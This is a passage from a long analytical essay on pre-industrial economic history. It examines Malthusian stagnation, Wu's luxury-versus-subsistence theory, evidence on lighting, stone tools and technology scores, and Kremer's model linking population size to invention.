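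Population growth can absorb progress in farming, but not in luxuries. So if a complete measure of living standards really was flat, luxury technology did not outpace farming. If better farming was also making the population grow, luxury technology must have improved too, because crowding would otherwise have left each person with fewer luxuries. Flat living standards and a growing population together therefore suggest progress in both, which is a better argument for Yglesias's side than the one he gave.

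Wu finds it very odd that subsistence and luxury technology should have kept pace with each other for ten thousand years. By Wu's count, world population grew at least a thousandfold between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, which would have required subsistence technology to improve about thirtyfold. (Wu's starting figure of several million people implies growth of only a few hundredfold, which would have required roughly a fifteenfold improvement.) Luxury technology would have had to improve by the same factor. Wu expects it to have improved faster, because a craftsman could keep a method secret while a farmer's neighbours could copy a new crop, and because manufacturing allows more division of labour.

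How closely the rates of progress in luxury and subsistence technology had to match depends on β, the share of spending that goes to luxuries. Suppose luxury technology improved by 10% a century and subsistence technology by 5%. If luxuries made up half of spending, as Wu assumes in one calculation, living standards would have more than tripled between 3000 BC and AD 1800. If they made up a fifth, living standards would have risen by about 60%, which is less than the swings Keynes allowed for.

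Clark's view of pre-industrial budgets therefore makes Wu's puzzle much smaller. Clark holds that people spent most of their income on food, shelter and clothing, with food alone taking 80% or more in the poorest societies, leaving little for anything else. But some of that food was a luxury in Wu's sense. By Clark's own figures, grain made up only about a fifth of the cost of English harvest workers' food in the early fifteenth century, and the rest was mostly meat, dairy, fish and beer.

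### Which goods affected population?

Wu tested the distinction on English data for the three centuries before 1800 by asking which goods raised births or lowered deaths when they became cheaper. Cheaper meat and other pasture goods had hardly any effect. Cheaper crops did have an effect, but it came almost entirely from barley and oats, the staple foods of the poor, which made up about 10% of the economy. Wu concludes that productivity could have risen in the other 90%, including wheat, beef, cotton and candles, without population growth using up the gain.

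It is hard to believe that wheat mattered so little. A bad harvest tends to raise the prices of all grains at once, which makes their effects difficult to separate. Families who could no longer afford wheat would also have switched to barley and oats, so the prices of those two may simply reflect how the poorest were faring.

The broader distinction has better support. Sharp and colleagues also found that higher industrial productivity was associated with a lasting rise in English wages. Wu contrasts maize and potatoes, which mainly added people, with tea, coffee and sugar. Jonathan Hersh and Joachim Voth estimated that by the end of the eighteenth century these last three goods had improved English lives as much as a 16% rise in income would have, and possibly a 20% rise.

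### Did migration hold luxuries back?

Wu's own solution to the puzzle is that migration spread subsistence technology further than luxury technology. Suppose one village finds a better way to grow flowers. People from other villages move in until crowding makes life there no better than elsewhere. The village now has more flowers per person than its neighbours but less bread, so deaths exceed births, and only a steady flow of newcomers keeps its numbers up. These newcomers bring their old villages' methods and gradually dilute the local skill with flowers. If a village instead finds a better way to make bread, its population outgrows the land, and the people who leave take the method with them.

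Conquest can have the same effect. Wu's example is the Chinese kingdom of Qin, whose rulers punished commerce, rewarded farming and restricted entertainment. Qin's people were poor, but its army defeated all six rival kingdoms.

To see how much migration this would take, Wu simulated a hundred neighbouring regions, with luxury technology improving by 1% a decade and subsistence technology by 0.5%. Average living standards rose about tenfold in 10,000 years when migrants carried no methods with them. The upward trend disappeared when migrants did bring their methods, even if only 0.1% of people a year would move to a neighbouring region twice as rich as their own.

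In this version, the newcomers' methods displace local ones even when the local ones are better. That may happen in an invasion, but Wu recognises that it is a poor description of a few farmhands arriving in a town. Wu therefore also ran a version in which people adopt only methods better than their own. Living standards rose more slowly than without migration, but they kept rising until about year 20,000. People have farmed for only about half that long, so peaceful migration alone would not explain why living standards were still flat in 1800.

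Wu also derives a formula for a world of two villages. Migration prevents a rise in living standards as long as luxury technology's lead in yearly growth is smaller than about

0.39 × (βγ)^(1/3) × σ^(4/3)

Here γ is the response of population growth to food per person, and σ is how much luxury technology varies at random from year to year. Without this variation, the villages would stay alike and nobody would have a reason to move. With β at 0.5, γ at 0.1 and σ at 2%, Wu finds that luxury technology could improve about 2.5 times as fast as subsistence technology without making people richer.

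But a γ of 0.1 per year is far too high. It implies that doubling food per person adds about 7 percentage points to yearly population growth, whereas DeLong estimates that a well-fed pre-industrial population grew by 1.4% a year. If γ is 0.09 per decade, as Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for England, luxury technology could improve only about 1.7 times as fast. The result is even more sensitive to σ, which is very hard to measure for any past society.

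The best evidence for Wu's pattern of migration comes from towns. Between 1600 and 1650, the urban population of northern Europe grew by 0.32% a year even though deaths exceeded births by 0.33%, so migrants from the countryside must have made up the difference. In England and Wales in 1881, most industrial counties had gained people through migration and most agricultural ones had lost them.

This shows that people moved towards places with more luxuries, but not that their arrival lowered the level of luxury technology there. Migrants to towns may well have learned urban trades instead. Disease also explains the high urban death rates more simply than scarce bread does. Moreover, by 1881 the Industrial Revolution was long over. For migration between distant regions, Wu says that data are hardly available, and relies on cases such as the invasions of Rome and Song China. These invasions did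 destroy a good deal, including the Romans' recipe for a durable cement, which disappeared until the early thirteenth century. But the Mongols came from thinly populated grassland and won largely as cavalry, so they are an awkward example of a people pushed outwards by plentiful food.

Wu also calls the theory a tautology. The theory defines luxuries as things that benefit individuals at the expense of their group, so competition between groups must hold luxuries back. Wu concludes that the theory is irrefutable, but because it is true by definition, we can learn little from it about how much competition held luxuries back in any real society. Answering that question requires evidence, and there is little so far.

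### Were living standards flat at all?

Wu also co-wrote *Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018), which draws a different conclusion from a very similar model. In that model, people can consume a second good that they enjoy but that has no effect on population. Wu assumes that stagnation was real and looks for its cause, whereas *Entertaining Malthus* argues that the assumption of long-run stagnation is doubtful, because newer data show that living standards varied much more than economists had thought. On its account, the Industrial Revolution is also less of a puzzle, since there was already some growth before it.

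In an earlier abstract of their paper (Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, 2014), they trace the belief in flat growth largely to historical measures of food production. They argue that technology brought more comfort to rich and poor alike, and that Malthus conceded in his later work that this was possible.

Measures based on food can mislead. Wu cites wages for the second half of the eighteenth century, when a day's work bought 7 kg of grain in both southern England and Vienna. But the English worker earned 8.3 grams of silver a day and the Viennese worker 3 grams, so the English worker could buy far more of the goods that merchants traded over long distances.

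However, the better income series cover more than food. National income estimates include manufacturing and trade, at least roughly, and still show no trend between 1300 and 1800 in most countries that have them. Income clearly rose in Britain, and the account that Dutta and colleagues give fits well there.

Cheaper luxuries also did much less for the poor than for the rich. Hoffman, Jacks and colleagues (2002) found that food became more expensive relative to luxuries between 1500 and the wars of 1790 to 1815. The poor depended heavily on food prices, so this change hurt people who spent nearly everything on bread while helping those who bought silk and hired servants.

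### The price of light

Artificial light is the standard example of progress that income figures miss. A price index that follows the price of lamps and fuel doesn't show how much more light people get from them. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) estimated the price of light itself, going back to Babylonian times. He found that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600, and so had understated the growth in its output by the same factor.

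To get the ancient figures, Nordhaus lit a simple oil lamp at home and measured its brightness. He told the NPR reporters Kestenbaum and Goldstein that a day's wages in Babylon bought perhaps ten minutes of light. A day's wages bought about five hours with nineteenth-century kerosene lamps, and about 20,000 hours by the 1990s.

Nearly all of this improvement came after 1800. Nordhaus's estimates, as quoted by the research institute AIER, show lighting efficiency improving by 0.04% a year between Babylonian lamps and the candles of the early nineteenth century, and by 3.5% a year from 1800 to 1992. The earlier rate is about 4% a century, close to DeLong's guess of 5% for technology as a whole before 1500. For this one luxury, at least, there is no sign of the fast early progress that the mechanism in Wu's theory is meant to hold back.

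Better lighting still saved work. According to HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, Nordhaus estimated that 1,000 lumen-hours, which an old 60-watt bulb gives off in about 70 minutes, took 58 hours of work in the Old Stone Age and about 5 in 1800. But light took up only about 4% of a middle-class urban household's income in 1800, according to econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018). At 0.04% a year, efficiency would improve about fourfold in 3,500 years, which for a good with a 4% share of spending would raise living standards by only about 6%.

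Most people probably gained less than that. According to *Seven centuries of energy services*, a history of lighting in the United Kingdom, most people before the mid-eighteenth century lived in near-complete darkness whenever there was no sun or moon. Even the president of Harvard, whose household spent two days making 78 pounds of candles in 1743, had run out six months later.

The evidence on lighting therefore supports Landsburg's view that income figures greatly understate progress since 1800. It gives much less support to the idea that they understate earlier progress by a comparable amount.

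### New goods, free time and culture

New goods are a harder case, because they have no earlier price to compare with. In *Material consumption before 1800*, a set of study questions, Clark lists goods that English consumers could buy in 1800 but that were impossibly expensive or didn't exist in 1200, including sugar, tea, cotton clothing, eyeglasses and newspapers. Clark then asks students how we can be sure that living standards had nevertheless advanced little.

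We can't be entirely sure how much such goods improved people's lives, because national income includes what people paid for eyeglasses but not what it was worth to a fifty-year-old weaver to see the thread again. A good's share of spending limits how much people gain when it becomes a little cheaper, but it is a much weaker guide to how much they gain from having it at all. Hersh and Voth tried to measure that second gain for tea, coffee and sugar, and their estimate of 16% is large enough to matter in a debate about whether England was richer in 1800 than in 1400.

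Free time is a luxury like flowers, since people enjoy it and it doesn't feed anyone, but a family that works less looks poorer in the income figures. An English labourer of the 1790s drank tea with sugar but, if Humphries and Weisdorf are right about the working year, worked more than twice as many days as one in the 1440s. In that case, some of the measured rise in English income came from giving up leisure, and a complete measure of living standards would subtract that loss.

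Culture is the hardest to value. A song or a story can spread to any number of people without using more land, so crowding doesn't reduce the gain. Migration may not hold culture back either. Wu separates luxuries that everyone wants from "provincial" ones that only members of one culture value. Outsiders don't move to get provincial luxuries, so these luxuries can improve. Wu thinks this is why pre-industrial cultures were so varied while material life was so monotonous.

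DeLong shrinks from putting a value on luxuries, culture and the technologies of domination, partly because they overlap. The *Epic of Gilgamesh* is a great poem, but it also tells its audience that the king is two-thirds god. DeLong calls culture both a source of meaning and a "brainwashing machine" that can persuade farmers to accept being exploited. It is also hard to decide what to measure, because more power over nature may not help people live well. Better means of domination count as an advance in capability but made most people's lives worse. So even if someone could measure all three, the total might be negative for an ordinary farmer.

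### What population growth can show

Using data on 5.5 million books published in Europe between 1450 and 1800, Queiró (2018) found that when a city produced more books, its population tended to grow faster afterwards. The link was strongest for books on technology and finance, but also held for medicine and history. European cities of this period grew mainly by attracting migrants, however, so the result may reflect migration rather than books helping to feed more people.

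The different kinds of improvement should leave roughly these traces:

| Improvement | In population | In income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Better crops, ploughs and food storage | Large | Temporary |
| Better hygiene and medicine | Large | Often negative, because of crowding |
| Cheaper fine cloth or candles | Little or none | Lasting, if the series includes these goods |
| New goods such as tea and eyeglasses | Little or none | Lasting but too small |
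| More free time | Little or none | None or negative |
| Songs, philosophy and private letters | Little or none | Little or none |

Premise 3 therefore holds for most of what ordinary people consumed, because most of it was food. It doesn't hold for most of Shindel's examples. A scribe who could write to relatives in a distant state could also keep grain accounts. The accounts may have helped feed a city, so population growth could at most reflect them, not the letters. Yglesias's claim that growing capability showed up in population is reasonable for farming and health, and for skills like bookkeeping that supported them. Neither population nor income can measure how much people advanced in philosophy, history or writing letters home.

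## Evidence of advancing technology that does not rely on counting people

Yglesias's evidence for premise 4, that capability grew steadily, was population growth. This is circular, because if we take a larger population as the sign of better technology, we can't also use it to show that better technology made the population larger. Economists often assume that technology raises population. Ashraf and Galor point out that Michael Kremer's study of world population did so without testing it.

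Researchers can test whether technology advanced either by ruling out everything else that could have made population grow or by measuring technology without counting people.

### What else makes a population grow

Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, imagine a change in climate that creates a land bridge from an inhabited continent to an empty one with the same natural resources. People cross the bridge and multiply until both continents are full. World population ends up twice as large, and everyone still hunts and gathers exactly as before. (Some real migrations did need inventions, such as boats or warm clothing.)

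A better climate can also raise population without migration, by producing more game and edible plants. Milder diseases can do the same, as can a government strong enough to stop people from killing one another and burning crops. Dow and Reed therefore count a rise in population as evidence of better technology only if density increased within one region, its natural resources stayed the same, and migration did not cause the increase.

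World population figures for prehistory can't meet that standard. According to Dow and Reed, researchers usually multiply the inhabited area by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. Because this method assumes a constant density, the figures grow only when people settle new land.

Later figures are not much better. Most economists rely on the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, but Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* calls its figures before 1500 little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones often worked out a country's population from their view of its economy, so inferring the state of the economy from their figures is again circular. Maddison's estimates are not an independent check, because he drew heavily on the same atlas for all those before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per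 capita changed over human history* (2023).

### DeLong's index

DeLong measures the world's technology by multiplying income per head by the square root of population. This is the A of the Malthusian model. Solving the model's equation for technology gives

A = y × (L / Z)^α

If land is constant and α is one half, A is proportional to y × √L. The index's growth rate therefore equals the growth rate of income plus half the growth rate of population.

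DeLong (2026), in *Theories of Economic History III*, chooses an exponent of one half by ruling out the extremes. An exponent of 0 would make the index equal to income per head, as if the number of people sharing the land did not matter. An exponent of 1 would make it equal to total output, as if an extra worker produced nothing. DeLong says he would love to adopt a better idea than the midpoint, but Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates from the Black Death in England, 0.49 and 0.54, support his choice.

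DeLong gives these growth rates, from which the last column follows:

| Era | Growth of the index per year | Growth per century |
|---|---|---|
| 8000–3000 BC | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 3000–1000 BC | 0.030% | 3.0% |
| 1000 BC–AD 150 | 0.060% | 6.2% |
| 150–800 | 0.007% | 0.7% |
| 800–1500 | 0.056% | 5.8% |
| 1500–1770 | 0.17% | 18.5% |
| 1770–1870 | 0.33% | 39% |

As long as income is flat, a different exponent changes technology growth in every era by the same proportion, so the slump after AD 150 remains. In an older table by DeLong, world population rises from 50 million in 1000 BC to 200 million in AD 150, and income is $900 a head at both dates. With an exponent of 0.5, technology doubles over those 1,150 years. With 0.3 it rises by only 52%, or 0.036% a year, and with 0.7 it rises by 164%, or 0.084% a year.

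A bigger problem is that the older table puts income at $900 at every date from 6000 BC to AD 1000. For those seven thousand years, the index is therefore just the square root of population and adds no information to the population figures.

The index would be much more useful with real income data. Suppose a disease becomes milder and population grows by 20%. Technology has not changed, so crowding lowers income from $900 to about $822, and the index stays the same. But if we have no income data and assume income is still $900, the index rises by almost 10%, and we mistake the population growth for a technological advance.

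The population figures are also uncertain. The older table gives 15 million people for 3000 BC, whereas DeLong now gives nearly 50 million in *MEMO TO SELF*. Unless the figure for 1000 BC also goes up, that revision removes almost all the population growth of the Bronze Age.

For earlier periods, the estimate of technology growth depends even on whom we count. In the lecture, DeLong starts with 5,000 people with incomes of $1,600 each in 70,000 BC and ends with 45 million with $1,200 each in 3000 BC. Half the population growth rate, minus the rate at which income fell, gives technology growth of about 0.006% a year. The 5,000 are a small group from whom most living people seem to get nearly all their ancestry. DeLong thinks that about 400,000 people lived in all the communities that left us their genes, and starting with that number lowers the estimate to 0.003%.

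People also spread across the world during this period, so the amount of land in use was not constant. If it grew fourfold, that alone would have doubled the index, which rose eightfold when calculated from the larger starting population.

DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, calls the numbers guesses that are "not just empirically but conceptually shaky". They are a reasonable summary of what the premises imply if the premises are true, but they do not test premise 4.

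### Counting technologies

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010), in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, measured technology by which techniques people used. For 1000 BC and AD 0 they relied on the *Atlas of Cultural Evolution*, which Peter Peregrine compiled from an encyclopedia of prehistory by more than 200 researchers. These data are very basic. They show whether people had writing or at least some other way of keeping records, whether they used pack animals or wheeled vehicles, whether they farmed, made pottery and worked metal, and whether their weapons were stone, bronze or iron.

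Comin and colleagues grouped the answers into agriculture, transport, communications, industry and military technology. A country with pottery but no metalwork, for example, gets half marks for industry. They averaged the five group scores to give the territory of each modern country a score between 0 and 1, based on the most advanced culture that lived there. For 1500 they compiled a longer list themselves, leaving out anything that Europeans brought to other continents after that date.

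| Average score | 1000 BC | AD 0 | AD 1500 (new list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| China | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| India, Pakistan and Bangladesh | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Africa, whole continent | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Americas | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Technology scores, which do not depend on population counts, rose almost everywhere between 1000 BC and AD 0. They also cover writing, one of Shindel's examples of a capability that population growth reflects poorly.

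Some of the rise comes from the method, however. Peregrine's atlas covers only prehistoric cultures, so every place with a written history automatically gets the top score. In 1000 BC those places were China under the Zhou dynasty and what Comin and colleagues call the Greco-Roman world, which included the Middle East and North Africa. By AD 0 they stretched from western Europe to China and included parts of eastern Africa. Comin and colleagues admit that they may be wrong to put those parts of Africa at the technological frontier. The Americas had no such places at either date, so their smaller rise, from 0.24 to 0.33, is probably the one in the table least distorted by the method.

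The scores measure the spread of techniques rather than their invention. The Middle East already had iron and writing in 1000 BC, so its score could hardly rise afterwards, whatever its people invented.

The scores for 1500 are lower because Comin and colleagues made the test harder, adding items such as printing, firearms, the magnetic compass and ships that could cross an ocean. A country that had kept every technique it used in AD 0 and learned nothing new would have scored much worse in 1500. The scores therefore can't be used to calculate a growth rate between the two dates. But nobody had firearms, printed books or magnetic compasses for navigation in AD 0, so the need for a new list is good evidence that the most advanced societies had improved their technology.

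Comin and colleagues also found that countries that were ahead in 1000 BC tended to be ahead in AD 0, and those ahead in AD 0 tended to be ahead in 1500. They think this is partly because each technique makes others easier to adopt. Historians of technology give many examples. Metalworking made Gutenberg's press possible, and the heavy plough, the horse collar and the nailed horseshoe were each more useful together than alone. Alternatively, some places may always have had better conditions for adopting new techniques. To test this, Comin and colleagues removed each country's average level and looked only at differences between its sectors. A country that was unusually strong in one sector still tended to stay strong in it, which fits the idea that techniques build on one another.

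The technology scores tend to be higher where a larger share of people lived in towns, which supports their accuracy. This support is weaker for the earlier dates, because the figures on towns come from the same atlas as the scores.

Testing whether technology increased population requires direct scores like these, because inferring technology from population would make the argument circular. Ashraf and Galor's check used technology scores for the years 1 and 1000, again with wild species as instruments, so it is evidence that technology increased population, at least in comparisons between countries.

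### Three million years of stone tools

Stone tools are nearly all that survives from most of the human past. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps needed to make these tools. Their sample was 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years*.

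Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports how many steps ancient toolmakers used to make stone tools. To find out how complicated a tool could be without its maker having learned from earlier generations, the researchers also counted the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, by people with no experience of shaping stone, and by striking flakes at random. These took between one and six steps. Tools from before about 1.8 million years ago stayed within that range. From then until about 600,000 years ago, toolmakers used four to seven steps, which is barely more. After that, they used between five and eighteen.

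Scientific American gives two examples from near the ends of the scale: a sharp 2.6-million-year-old flake from Ethiopia that took 3 steps to make, and a roughly 10,000-year-old blade from Finland that took 19.

Paige and Perreault conclude that people began building on the techniques of earlier generations around 600,000 years ago. The date is rough because their 62 toolmaking sequences span 3.3 million years, an average of about one every 50,000 years. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences*, a more recent comparison, puts some of the change earlier. It shows that toolmaking in the Acheulean, the hand-axe tradition that began about 1.7 million years ago, involved more layers of steps within steps than earlier toolmaking or chimpanzee tool use.

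More steps do not necessarily make a better tool, though. In *Identifying Major Transitions in the Evolution of Lithic Cutting Edge Production Rates*, Muller and Clarkson (2016) measured something closer to productivity, the length of sharp edge a toolmaker gets from a gram of stone. An expert and a less experienced toolmaker broke up 44 pieces of Texan flint using eight prehistoric techniques. Muller and Clarkson then photographed the 5,930 flakes larger than 2 cm and measured their edges on a computer.

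Smashing a stone on an anvil, one of the oldest stone toolmaking techniques, produced 10.4 mm of cutting edge per gram. Pressing thin blades off a prepared stone, one of the most recent, produced 25.9 mm. Crawford uses these figures in Roots of Progress to argue that we find progress as far back as we look.

The comparison between the two extremes exaggerates the advance. The anvil technique used much smaller stones, and Muller and Clarkson tried it only three times. Their averages for whole periods are more reliable: 16.1 mm for the oldest group of techniques, 21.2 mm for those of the Middle Palaeolithic (which ended roughly 45,000 years ago) and 24.2 mm for later ones. Only the first increase is statistically significant. The second may reflect who did the work, because only the expert used the latest techniques. When the expert made blades with the best Middle Palaeolithic technique, the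 yield was 26.1 mm, as good as that of any later technique.

Toolmakers took more than two million years to get about 50% more edge from the same amount of stone. At the rate that DeLong's index gives for 1000 BC to AD 150, technology improves by that much in under 700 years. But edge length is a narrow measure, which leaves out the bow, the fishing net, sewn clothing and anything else that people made from wood, fibre or skin.

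### Long pauses and lost skills

Dow and Reed describe the changes in tools before farming as episodic. Well over 100,000 years passed between the first anatomically modern humans and the end of the Middle Palaeolithic. The blades, bone tools and grinding stones of the Upper Palaeolithic then took tens of thousands of years to spread from region to region. *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition*, a study of eight tool collections from the eastern Mediterranean, dates the big gain in cutting edge to some time after the Upper Palaeolithic began, when people started making very small blades.

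Population estimates show no sign of hidden progress during the pauses either. Dow and Reed reviewed studies of regions including western Europe, Peru and Australia, and found that populations either stayed roughly constant for thousands of years or rose and fell with the climate.

Dow and Reed argue that foragers become so good at getting the foods they already eat that they have little left to learn about them, and they learn nothing about the plants and animals they ignore. When the climate improves, their numbers grow until some of them have to try other foods, and learning starts again. If people remember the new techniques when the climate turns bad, each swing leaves them somewhat more capable. Dow and Reed find signs that in southwest Asia the climate improved, then the population grew, and then diets widened and tools got better. They see this around 45,000 years ago and again after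 the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. In these cases population growth came before the new technology, the reverse of the order in Yglesias's argument.

Dow and Reed conclude that growth before farming was typically zero, and that even a very small growth rate would have transformed these societies within a few thousand years. They overstate the effect of such slow growth. DeLong's rate for 48,000 to 8000 BC, 0.002% a year, adds up to 2% in a thousand years and 22% in ten thousand, which archaeologists would have trouble distinguishing from no growth.

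Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of the earliest African sites with stone tools and found no gap long enough to suggest that people ever forgot how to make them. This does not rule out the kind of lost skills that Crawford suspects, because people can keep making simple flakes after losing a more refined technique. Muller and Clarkson note that blade-making appeared and disappeared in many regions.

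Later losses are easier to document. Some Roman techniques disappeared in medieval Europe, and the Chinese gave up the ocean voyages that had taken them to East Africa. The Chinese had the wheelbarrow in ancient times, and perhaps the Greeks did too, but it does not appear in medieval European sources until the late twelfth century. DeLong argues that progress was not guaranteed, citing the collapse of Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean and the centuries after the Han and Roman empires fell.

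The index does not show the first of these collapses. DeLong's older table gives the same growth rate, 0.030% a year, for 3000 to 1500 BC and for 1500 to 1000 BC, although the collapse happened in the second period. Most likely, someone drew a smooth line between two guesses. When a long-run chart shows technology advancing smoothly in ancient times, the smoothness may just come from interpolation.

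### What "steadily" can mean

"Capability grew steadily" could mean that it grew at a constant rate, that its growth kept speeding up, or only that it usually grew, with interruptions. Which of these is true depends on the period.

Technology did not advance at a constant rate during the Palaeolithic. For more than two and a half million years, toolmakers hardly went beyond what an untrained person can do. Then, in the last 600,000 years, the number of steps in making a tool more than doubled. Progress sped up over the whole period, but within any one community technology usually stood still, with only occasional advances. A hunter 100,000 years ago very probably used the same tools as their great-great-grandparents and great-great-grandchildren.

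Technology broadly advanced from the start of farming to 1500, with interruptions. Writing, metals and wheeled transport spread widely between 1000 BC and AD 0, and by 1500 people in the leading societies had many techniques that no one had in AD 0. They had also lost some techniques, and the advance was uneven. Bouscasse and colleagues found no measurable productivity growth in England before 1600.

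It is harder to tell whether progress was speeding up. DeLong's growth rates rise from 0.005% to 0.060% a year between the early farming villages and the Roman Empire, but this only reflects a rise in guessed population growth. The rate for 800 to 1500 is no higher than the rate for 1000 BC to AD 150. Comin and colleagues' scores can't show whether progress sped up, because the list of technologies changed.

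The evidence that technological progress sped up is much stronger for 1500 to 1800, at least in Europe. English productivity began to grow around 1600. *Complexity and technological evolution*, a critique of the idea that technology always becomes more complex, describes a study by Lehman that counted outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields, including chemistry, geology and mathematics. The number began to rise with the scientific revolution. The count is only indirect evidence, because Lehman counted science rather than technology and later scholars decided which contributions were outstanding. This report has no comparable measure for Asia or Africa in these centuries, and Comin and colleagues' scores stop at 1500.

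Even in Europe, faster progress did not reach most workers quickly. Crawford gives the example of the threshing machine, which separates grain from its husk. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636, but inventors' early machines bruised the grain or broke. Working machines existed by the late 1700s, and one source of about 1800 credits a workman named Stevenson with building almost all of those in England. Most farmers had to wait a few more decades, until machine shops equipped for making steam engines could produce the parts and railways could deliver the machines. An economist who measured farm output in 1790 would have found hardly any effect from the invention, though the idea was already about 150 years old.

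## More people, more ideas: the feedback that sped up growth and ended the trap

The Malthusian model takes the growth of technology as given, so it can't explain why inventions came faster in 1700 than in 5000 BC. Kremer suggested in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that population growth was the reason. Extra people used up the gains from each invention, but they also added to the number who might think of the next one. If he is right, the population growth that kept incomes flat for thousands of years eventually made them rise.

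### Why more people may mean more ideas

Any number of farmers can use the same plough design, and none of them loses anything when a neighbour copies it. Economists call goods like this nonrival. The plough itself is different, because two farmers can't use it at the same time, and so is land, because a field that feeds one family can't also feed another. An invention also takes the same effort to make however many people end up using it.

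Suppose someone in the valley, where 1,000 people each have $500 a year, finds a way to produce 1% more from the same fields. The idea is worth $5,000 a year there. In a country of a million equally poor people, the same idea would be worth $5 million a year and would be no harder to think of. The country also has a thousand times as many people who might think of it.

An extra person leaves everyone else with slightly less land, but may also come up with an idea that others can use. Economists describe this as a scale feedback, in which a larger population produces more ideas, which then support more people.

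The population that matters for new ideas is everyone in contact with one another, even if ideas take centuries to travel between them, so populous countries needn't be richer than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology invented all over the world.

Boserup also linked population growth to better technology, but thought that crowding, rather than the number of possible inventors, drove people to change their methods. In Dow and Reed's example, a land bridge opens to an empty continent, and the population eventually doubles without becoming more crowded. Under Kremer's theory, invention should speed up as long as the two continents stay in touch, but Boserup's theory gives no reason to expect this.

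Kremer objects that if pressure drove invention, invention should have slowed as people grew richer, but income and the speed of invention have tended to rise together. The objection is strong for the past few centuries but weak for earlier times, when income hardly rose. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that hunger need not lead to invention, because people who run short of food can move away, trade with others or rely more on foods they already eat. Both theories may be partly true, since hunger could determine when farmers adopt a new method and population size could determine how many new methods are available.

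### From more ideas to faster growth

In the simplest version of Kremer's model, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention raises the technology level by the same percentage. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast:

μ = g × L

Here μ is the growth rate of technology, L is population and g is research productivity, the amount that each person adds. In a Malthusian economy with constant income, population grows at n = μ / α. Putting the two together gives

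n = (g / α) × L

The growth rate of population is proportional to population, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. If the valley takes 1,000 years to grow from 1,000 people to 2,000, it takes only another 500 years to reach 4,000 and another 250 to reach 8,000. The model implies that the valley's population would become infinite 2,000 years after the start, so it has to break down before then. If technology improved at a constant rate instead, every doubling would take equally long.

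It is a strong assumption that each invention adds the same percentage. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation, which Kremer also uses:

dA/dt = g × L × A^φ

The left side is the amount by which the technology level A rises in a year. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more:

- If φ is 1, an inventor today adds the same percentage as an inventor in the Stone Age, which is the simple version of the model.
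- If φ is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help inventors, as metalworking helped Gutenberg, but not enough to keep the percentage from falling.
- If φ is 0, each inventor adds the same absolute amount, which becomes a smaller and smaller percentage as technology improves.
- If φ is negative, people found the easy ideas first, and new ones keep getting harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, g × L / A^(1−φ). As long as income stays constant, A rises in proportion to L^α, so population growth is proportional to

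L^(1−α(1−φ))

With α at one half, doubling the population doubles its growth rate if φ is 1, raises it by 41% if φ is 0, and leaves it unchanged if φ is −1. If φ is below −1, growth slows as population rises. In general, growth accelerates only if α(1−φ) is less than 1. A low α makes this condition easier to meet, because each improvement in technology then supports a larger increase in the number of possible inventors.

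Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable*, adds that people often make the same discovery independently, so twice as many inventors produce less than twice as many ideas. If the number of ideas rises with the number of inventors to the power λ, growth accelerates only if α(1−φ) is less than λ. Jones sets λ at 0.75, φ at 0.5 and α at one third, and these values easily meet the condition. Kremer roughly estimates φ at 0.4 by combining modern growth rates with the long-run pattern.

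The same condition determines whether people in Jones's model can ever escape the trap. If it doesn't hold, technology keeps improving and population grows without limit, but income per head never takes off. The world Yglesias describes, with real progress and flat incomes, could then have lasted forever.

Even if population had no effect on invention, growth could also accelerate if φ were large enough. Kremer calculates that a φ of about 4 would reproduce the long-run pattern in that case. But at that value, the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have made technology grow eight times as fast, and no acceleration close to that occurred.

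A larger population could also make each person less inventive by making everyone poorer. With α at one third, Kremer finds that a sudden increase in population slows total invention only if a person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income (or the square, with α at one half). This may help explain why some poor, crowded countries produced few inventions. But when population grows because technology has improved, income returns to its earlier level, and the larger population should produce more ideas.

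### A million years of population growth

To test the model, Kremer divided the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 intervals and compared the world's population at the start of each with how fast it grew during the interval. For each additional billion people, yearly growth was 0.52 percentage points faster. The fitted line also passed very close to the origin, as the simple model requires. The table applies this slope to some of Kremer's population figures.

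| Interval starting in | Population (millions) | Growth per year implied by the slope | Growth per year in Kremer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.003% | 0.034% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.026% | 0.139% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.089% | 0.056% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.139% | 0.189% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

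The model fits very well for one so simple. From the year 1000 onwards, population growth was within about 40% of the rate the model implies in every interval except three. The world's population stagnated or fell in those three, which included the Mongol invasions, the Black Death, and the Thirty Years' War and fall of the Ming dynasty.

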